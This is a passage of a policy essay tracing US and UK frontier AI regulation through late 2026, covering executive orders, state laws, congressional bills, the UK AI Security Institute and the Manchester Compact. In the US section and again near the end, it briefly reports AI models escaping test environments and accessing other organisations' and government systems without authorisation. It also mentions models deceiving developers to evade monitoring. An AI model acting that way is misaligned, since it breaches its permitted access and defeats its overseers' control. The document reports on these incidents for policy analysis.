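The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it also asked NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. Officials who saw civil rights rules as ideology could still see an engineered virus as a threat to the country. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) nonetheless described all of Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

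### What the states kept

While the federal order was still in force, California nearly went much further. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators then shifted from liability to transparency, proposing bills in California, New York and Michigan that would make large developers publish their safety protocols.

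Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It uses the revoked order's threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

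These laws are stronger than Biden's order in one respect, because they require companies to publish their plans, while under the order only the government saw the reports. Repealing the laws also takes a legislature, so Trump could not remove California's 10^26 threshold with a signature, as he could the federal one.

States also continued the Blueprint's approach. Colorado passed the broadest law in May 2024, requiring reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. After companies objected, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Illinois amended its human rights law so that from January 2026 employers must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and may not use it in a way that discriminates. In Congress, Senator Edward Markey introduced an AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024, but it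 did not advance.

In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer reported that the committee made broadband funding conditional on states not regulating AI, so that the moratorium would fit the rules for a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, which the White House said created an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order specifically criticised Colorado's law. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, though it can direct federal lawyers to sue the state or threaten to withhold grants.

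*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus, despite this opposition, on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. The requirement is modest, since a company can comply by publishing a poor plan, but it places a legal duty on developers concerning catastrophic risk, which the federal government no longer did.

### The return of frontier risk in 2026

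The Trump administration at first showed little interest in replacing it, but in March 2026 published a legislative framework for AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists topics that include children, creators, free speech and the workforce, but not catastrophic risk or discrimination.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, this demonstration had changed the government's position, which years of arguments had failed to do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws.

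The shift was uneven. In May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, then called off the signing hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) blames a few last-minute calls and notes that the order had already disclaimed any mandatory authority.

Trump signed a version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials were to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out using this part of the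 order to create any compulsory licence or approval.

The two presidents' orders make an odd pair:

| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Training compute | A secret test of cyber abilities |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Reports from the developer | Access to the model itself |
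| Compulsory? | Yes | No |

Trump's order solves the problem of the two nearly identical models, because a test of abilities would treat them alike. Access is also more useful than a report, since officials can look for abilities the developer missed. But the classified benchmark would not identify a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking. A developer who expected a bad result could also decline to take part.

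Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the order rejected licensing but laid the groundwork for a compulsory system, above all by creating a government test for when a model has become dangerous. That seems right, though the public has had little chance to inspect this groundwork. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finished the voluntary framework in August and had still not published it in September.

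By then, AI models had already got online before their release. Anthropic had reported four incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links these incidents to a two-page accord that Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed on 29 September. The accord calls for controls on models during training as well as deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

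The accord is more demanding than the promises of July 2023, which had no auditor and gave boards no role. It also calls on companies to keep their models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, as had happened in the recent tests. But it has the same legal weight as the earlier promises. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change the White House celebrated in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term applies to all AI, presumably including the software that scores tenants. In 2016 officials had used a similar word for a distant possibility that they thought should have little effect on policy.

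The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Michael Kratsios, the director of the OSTP, attended the meeting where the deadlines were set. Auditors whom a company hires, and can presumably replace, are a weaker version of the evaluators the OSTP had asked for in the Blueprint, whom a company could not easily shut out.

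### The bills before Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, the first serious federal bill of the year. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would have established CAISI in statute, so that a president could no longer abolish it alone, but it could also have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

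Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the laws in California and New York. The draft was broader in some ways, since it did not require a catastrophe to arise from a single incident. But its list of reportable safety incidents left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which the state laws include.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part into a separate bill in July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as a risk-based national framework. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supported the bill, explained that it would take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Under that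 division, Washington would have taken over frontier risk and left the Blueprint's concerns to the states.

Congress was slow to act. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 16 September, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for compulsory standards set by the government rather than the companies, with room for stricter state laws. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on extinction risks, as well as Consumer Reports and Common Cause, which usually work on faulty products and fair elections respectively. In 2023, people had often presented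 extinction risk and these everyday concerns as rival causes.

By early December there were three major bills, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, a power Biden's order had not provided.

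Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, despite Section 3(c). If they are right, the voluntary system has become less voluntary in practice than on paper. That is bad for companies, which can't appeal against a refusal that officially doesn't exist, and for the public, which can't tell what standard the government applied.

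The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use, so it would cover research models that have no customers. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, such as breaking into another company's systems. CAISI could also limit how fast developers increased their models' capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

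It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though its only Republican supporter is Representative Celeste Maloy. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect, whereas Mythos changed the administration's mind in less than three months. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

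## How quickly did London move beyond the white paper, and did it last?

By early November 2023, less than eight months after the white paper, the British government had put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, signed a warning about catastrophic harm from AI with 27 other countries and the EU, and set up an institute to test the most capable models. The institute has since continued under a new government and a new name. The law has changed much less. Conservative and then Labour ministers accepted that the developers of these models would need binding rules, but by early December 2026 neither party had passed any. Existing regulators still dealt with most uses of AI, much as the white paper had proposed.

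### How long each step took

| Date | Event | Step | Days after the white paper | Days after the 2022 policy paper | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce | Institution funded, mainly to build capability | 26 | 280 | 145 |
| 24 May 2023 | The prime minister and three AI companies acknowledge "existential threats" | Statement | 56 | 310 | 175 |
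| 7 June 2023 | The government announces a summit on AI safety | Statement | 70 | 324 | 189 |
| 18 June 2023 | Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the Taskforce | Institution gets a leader | 81 | 335 | 200 |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Statement, with other countries | 217 | 471 | 336 |
| 2 November 2023 | The government launches the AI Safety Institute | Institution | 218 | 472 | 337 |
| 6 February 2024 | Ministers set out a case for binding rules | Statement | 314 | 568 | 433 |
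| 6 December 2026 | The business secretary rejects a law requiring independent testing | Still no duty | 1,348 | 1,602 | 1,467 |

The money came first but is weak evidence of a change of mind. The government had announced the Taskforce two weeks before the white paper, so in April it was funding an existing plan. (Some press coverage gives the date as 25 April, which would add a day.)

London first moved significantly beyond the white paper on 24 May, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, discussed the risks of AI with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). Their joint statement, quoted by The National (2023), listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The white paper, published eight weeks earlier in March, had mentioned existential risk in half a sentence and left it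 to a monitoring team that did not yet exist.

London looks slower if the count starts in July 2022, when ministers told regulators to concentrate on real risks rather than hypothetical ones. From then, it took 310 days for the prime minister to issue a statement about existential risks and 472 days for the government to launch a body whose main job was to study such dangers.

### From building models to testing them

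The Taskforce's purpose changed in stages over about six months, as the government's descriptions of it show. The white paper's short paragraph was about helping Britain develop and use foundation models. The UK government's press release announcing the money, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, kept that emphasis and made the Taskforce responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability". According to the IET's *Government invests £100m in next generation AI taskforce*, the aim was "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of safe and reliable models in fields such as healthcare and education. Sovereign capabilities are those that do not depend on foreign companies. Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, whose job had been to get a product to the public quickly.

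The April announcement, reproduced in insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), already promised that the Taskforce would prioritise the safety and reliability of these systems, which it called the greatest capability Britain could develop. But the stated aim was for people and businesses to trust the models enough to adopt them. This is closer to the Blueprint's idea of product safety than to testing for dangerous abilities.

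In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers knew his views, because two months earlier he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". In the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak spoke of leadership in "AI safety and development", now naming safety first, and Hogarth linked the job to the coming summit.

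By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Widespread adoption was no longer the main theme, and Hogarth's first progress report described the mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate risks at the frontier of AI. He wrote that the department employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. His new advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the head of GCHQ.

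The last stage was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced in a speech on 26 October and launched a week later. It took over the Taskforce's safety work, while the science department remained responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the British industry. The government therefore kept its original aim but pursued it outside the institute. This was probably wise, since an institute that had to promote AI while investigating its risks would have had trouble doing either well.

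The UK government said in February 2024 that the institute had three functions: testing advanced models, carrying out basic research on safety, and sharing information with other governments, companies, academics and the public. Officials said the first problem was that nobody in government fully understood what the most powerful systems could do. They also said that the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system "safe", because existing tests might not justify such a verdict.

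If the institute tests a new chatbot and finds that it can guide someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus, its staff can tell the developer, suggest safeguards and warn ministers. That is a large improvement on the white paper's central risk team, which would have depended on somebody else to discover the danger. But the developer can still release the chatbot, and can refuse to give the institute access to the model at all.

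### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Sunak held his summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which was published on the first day.

The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It named misuse and problems of control as sources of that harm, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. By signing it, the British government endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm and loss of control, neither of which the white paper had named.

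The Declaration's commitments were much looser than its warning. The parties agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies in response. Those policies might include transparency from developers, ways of measuring dangerous abilities, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government. The parties also promised to support an international research network and to meet again. The Declaration recognised that national approaches might differ and set no deadlines, thresholds or penalties, so a government could claim to have kept its word after doing very little.

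It also covered bias, privacy, fairness and human rights, though more briefly. More than 100 campaigners, unions and researchers told Sunak before the summit, in a letter partly organised by Connected by Data, that it had marginalised the people AI affected most. The complaint that extreme risks were crowding out present harms was stronger against the summit, which was devoted to frontier AI, than against the white paper.

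Some of the side agreements were more practical. Several governments and leading companies agreed that states should help test the next generation of models before and after release, and companies promised the new British institute priority access. China signed the Declaration but did not join this agreement. Before the summit, the technology secretary had asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and according to the UK government all seven did. Her department also published a guide to nine emerging safety practices, including securing model weights.

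Governments also commissioned an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. These results were useful, but a company could withdraw from all its promises without breaking the law.

### Parliament asks for a bill

Two months before the summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had heard Michael Cohen's warning about human extinction, published an interim report on governing AI. It listed twelve challenges, starting with bias and ending with existential risk. The committee welcomed the white paper as a first effort but thought it already risked falling behind the technology.

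The committee wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech that November, for reasons that did not depend on any view about extinction. Ministers had said they expected to give regulators a legal duty of due regard for the white paper's principles, which required legislation. The coming session would also be the last before a general election, so if ministers missed it, Parliament was unlikely to pass anything until 2025 at the earliest. By then other countries' rules, above all the EU's, might have become the standard that companies followed.

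The King's Speech on 7 November, five days after the summit ended, included a bill on self-driving vehicles but no general AI bill. The vehicles bill became law in May 2024, so Parliament took a single session to close a regulatory gap that the white paper had used as an example. This suggests that a shortage of parliamentary time was not the only obstacle to a law on frontier models. Ministers also had not decided what such a law should require, as they had for self-driving vehicles.

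### What people told the government

The consultation on the white paper received 409 written responses, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI regulation* (2023). Officials also spoke to 364 people at meetings and workshops. Ministers replied on 6 February 2024. The table shows how the government summarised opinion on some of the main proposals.

| Subject | How respondents reacted |
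|---|---|
| The five principles | Over half agreed that they would cover the key risks if implemented well |
| The central functions | Nearly all were in favour |
| A legal duty of due regard | Most thought it would strengthen regulators' mandates |
| Existing ways to get redress | Most thought them inadequate |
| Relying on existing law to allocate responsibility for AI | Most disagreed that it would be fair and effective |
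| Measuring compute to govern foundation models | Half thought it an inadequate basis for rules |

Respondents liked the general design but were unhappy about the same weak points that the Ada Lovelace Institute had identified, namely what happened to people after something went wrong and who was responsible along a chain of companies. This pattern makes sense, although people who answer government consultations are not a representative sample and the summary seldom gives exact figures.

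Nearly a quarter of respondents said it was hard to work out who was legally responsible for a foundation model's results. They gave hypothetical cases in which the model's developer and the company using it were both at fault. About a fifth worried about the data developers used for training. Some were concerned that models could leak or that malicious people could use open-source ones, but a similar number stressed the benefits of open release. A few wanted moratoriums, bans or limits, and a few raised existential risk.

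Half of respondents thought compute was an inadequate measure, even though ministers had worded the question cautiously. Some wanted the government to look instead at what models could do and how people used them. Ministers accepted that compute was an imperfect proxy, but argued that some controls might have to apply before a model could be tested to find out what it could do.

Ministers therefore suggested a threshold that combined training compute with capability benchmarks, meaning tests in areas where high ability brings high risk. They did not specify whether a model had to meet both criteria or only one. Suppose one company plans an enormous training run but its previous model was poor at biology, while another plans a run a fifth of the size and its previous model was excellent at biology. Both companies would be covered if meeting either criterion were enough, but perhaps neither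 would be if a model had to meet both. Ministers also gave no figures, and they expected to revise the thresholds as the technology changed.

### Ministers concede the gap

The February response went much further than the white paper on the most capable models, which it called "highly capable general-purpose AI". Ministers still preferred to regulate most AI by its use, but they now wrote that for this small group of systems, that approach might miss significant risks and leave developers unaccountable. These systems posed some of the greatest potential risks, yet existing regulation covered them least and their developers had the least clear legal responsibilities. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had been telling the government much the same since 2022.

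A fictional case shows how the thinking had changed. Count Your Pennies Ltd, an accountancy firm, buys a recruitment tool from a British company called Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. An investigation finds that the tool discriminates and was built on a foreign company's foundation model, trained on biased employment records. Under equality law, the accountancy firm will usually be liable and the toolmaker may occasionally be, but it is difficult to hold anyone further up the supply chain liable, such as the foreign company.

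The white paper had used a similar example about a recruitment company, but without a foundation model. Adding the model made the law hard to apply to the company best placed to fix the fault. Because the example concerned hiring, one of the Blueprint's main subjects, it also shows that the gap in the law was not limited to catastrophic risks.

The UK government addressed several points about catastrophic risk that the white paper had left out. It defined artificial general intelligence, which the white paper had mentioned without explanation, and noted that some companies thought they might build it within 20 years, while other experts expected it to take many decades, if it happened at all. It also acknowledged that someone could use a drug discovery model to create harmful compounds. In a short passage on "autonomy risks", it reported that some experts believed future AI agents might actively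 reduce human control and increase their own influence. Ministers rightly called the likelihood of this debated, and said the institute would test for such hazardous abilities.

They also acknowledged that voluntary promises might not hold, because companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems and commercial incentives might not always match the public good. Voluntary arrangements would become harder to manage if more companies reached the frontier.

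### The conditions for a law

After this diagnosis, a reader might have expected a bill. The response said instead that every country would eventually need legislation "once understanding of risk has matured". Before the British government introduced any binding measures, it would have to be satisfied that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and it had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
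- it could not be confident enough that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- new rules would significantly reduce risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition

Together the conditions set a high bar because all of them had to be met, though each sounds sensible on its own. The first depended on knowledge that the institute could gain only with the companies' consent. The last required confidence about a rule's effects before anyone had tried it. The conditions also applied equally to light and heavy measures, so a duty to report large training runs would have had to meet the same test as a ban on them.

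The second condition was the easiest to meet, since it required only one uncooperative company. In May 2024 the Commons committee said in its final report that it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. Ministers did not treat this as a reason to legislate.

They also did not pursue the white paper's idea of reporting large training runs. By February 2024 the United States had begun to require such reports under Executive Order 14110, and the British response mentioned such reporting as something other countries were exploring. The response ended its discussion with questions, including when it might be necessary to pause a model's development, and promised an update by the end of the year.

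### What the response kept

For all but the most capable models, the response confirmed the white paper's design of five principles, no new regulator and no immediate legislation. Ministers still expected to add the duty of due regard after a trial period, but were in no hurry, and wrote that a non-statutory approach "currently offers critical adaptability".

The framework became more concrete. The government recruited a risk assessment team and planned to consult on its register of AI risks during 2024. It asked fourteen regulators, including those for nuclear power, medicines and schools, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. It also funded a pilot advice service, run by four regulators, for companies like the fictional insurer in the white paper.

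Ministers dropped the shared pool of AI experts, even though most respondents had supported it, because regulators had said they needed skills and tools suited to their own fields. They offered regulators a £10 million fund instead, which would have come to about £700,000 each if split evenly between the fourteen bodies. The Taskforce alone had started with ten times as much as the whole fund. On funding, the campaigners who complained before Bletchley had a point, since regulators dealing with everyday harms had received far less new money than researchers studying the frontier.

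### Labour's promise

The Conservatives never published the promised update on developers' responsibilities, because they lost the general election of 4 July 2024. Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech two weeks after the election, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but the accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

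For some months a bill seemed close. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the institute independent of ministers. The plan was modest, since the companies had already promised to do what the law would require, but it would have created Britain's first legal duty on frontier developers.

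The bill did not appear. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they were now planning a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and take at least another year. Musicians and publishers were fighting AI companies over copyright, so combining the two subjects held up the rules on testing, which had much less opposition.

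In the same month as the first delay, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year earlier, the government had said that the institute's tests would also assess models' effects on society. Four months after the renaming, the US government removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Both countries continued technical work on models' dangerous abilities, but that work became more separate from the concerns raised in the Blueprint.

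### The pressure of 2026

By autumn 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister and the argument about legislation had become much more urgent. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties matched to each system's risk. In October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

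Events that month also showed how little control Britain had over its own testing. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed reports in *The Telegraph* that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The institute had got its access back, but the block was a kind of risk that ministers had not discussed in February 2024. They had worried then that a company might break its promise, not that a foreign government might stop a willing company from keeping it.

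The strongest call for a law came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The Commons committee praised the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but said Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that the institute would see a model before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act if the institute and a developer disagreed about a model's safety.

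The committee identified ten gaps. The government had no statutory power to demand access to models or halt their deployment, and developers did not have to report incidents or show evidence of safety before releasing a model. There were too few controls on training and on developers' internal use of models, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The other gaps concerned undefined risk thresholds, independent checks on companies' claims, compensation, and whistleblower protection.

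Several of these gaps already existed in March 2023, but by 2026 the committee could cite AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. In 2023 MPs asked mainly for a small bill to strengthen existing regulators. Three years later they also wanted powers to stop a company, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

### The Manchester Compact and the missing bill

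Burnham answered questions from senior MPs on 30 November, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked about companies that had begun to use AI to improve AI without people in the loop. Burnham quoted a letter he had just received from the institute, which said that companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that nobody knew how far the process would go.

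In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" and said that humans must always keep control over AI systems. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in
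- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it

This is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, especially on incidents and outside checks, but it is only a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, more than four and a half years after the white paper. He accepted that governments might need to act sooner. When asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill.

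The institution, at least, has continued to receive money. The autumn Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say in the announcement how much will go to testing.

The nearest thing to a new legal duty is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly tightens the rules for essential services such as energy and water, brings data centres into scope and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause that the government added to its proposals in October, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that description is right, the clause would close one of the committee's largest gaps and reverse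 the white paper's position that the framework would not change how far British law reached abroad. But the clause would give ministers a power to use at their discretion without setting a requirement for every developer, and Burnham himself acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

A week after Burnham's warning, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out the more direct approach, a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected calls for such a law because Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. He pointed out that companies build the leading models first in the United States and then, after a delay, in China. "This is not something any one country could pass a law for," he said, according to Faisal's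 *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026).

He is right that Britain cannot slow frontier AI development by itself. Requiring developers to share test results or report incidents is a much smaller demand. The EU's AI Act has placed such duties on the developers of the most capable models since August 2025. Most of the large American developers signed the accompanying code of practice and stayed in the EU market, although Meta refused to sign. Britain is a smaller market with less bargaining power, but the EU's experience suggests that a light duty is unlikely to drive every developer away.

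Reynolds's argument also reverses the 2024 policy. Ministers said then that they would consider a law if voluntary cooperation proved unreliable. In 2026, after the White House had briefly cut off the institute's access, the fear of losing access became a reason not to pass one. A government that follows both rules will never legislate alone, because it will see no need for a law while cooperation works and will fear losing access if cooperation is fragile.

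### Does the framework of March 2023 still apply?

For ordinary uses of AI, the white paper's basic design has largely lasted through two changes of prime minister and one of governing party. Companies that use AI still have to follow data protection, equality and consumer law and the rules of their own sectors. On 20 November 2026 the government replied to the human rights committee's call for a comprehensive law, and Business Quarter reports that the reply emphasised the continuing role of specialist regulators.

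The five principles themselves never acquired legal force, and Parliament has not passed the duty of due regard. Regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office published plans in spring 2024 that explained how their work fitted the principles. But it is hard to say how much of a regulator's behaviour in 2026 is due to the principles and how much to the laws it would have enforced anyway.

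One of those laws, data protection law, is now looser. The Conservatives' data protection bill lapsed at the 2024 election, but Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the bill's looser rules on fully automated decisions. A woman rejected by a recruiter's software in December 2026 has no new right under the framework. She still relies on equality and data protection law, as she would have in March 2023, but data protection law now gives the recruiter more freedom to let the software decide.
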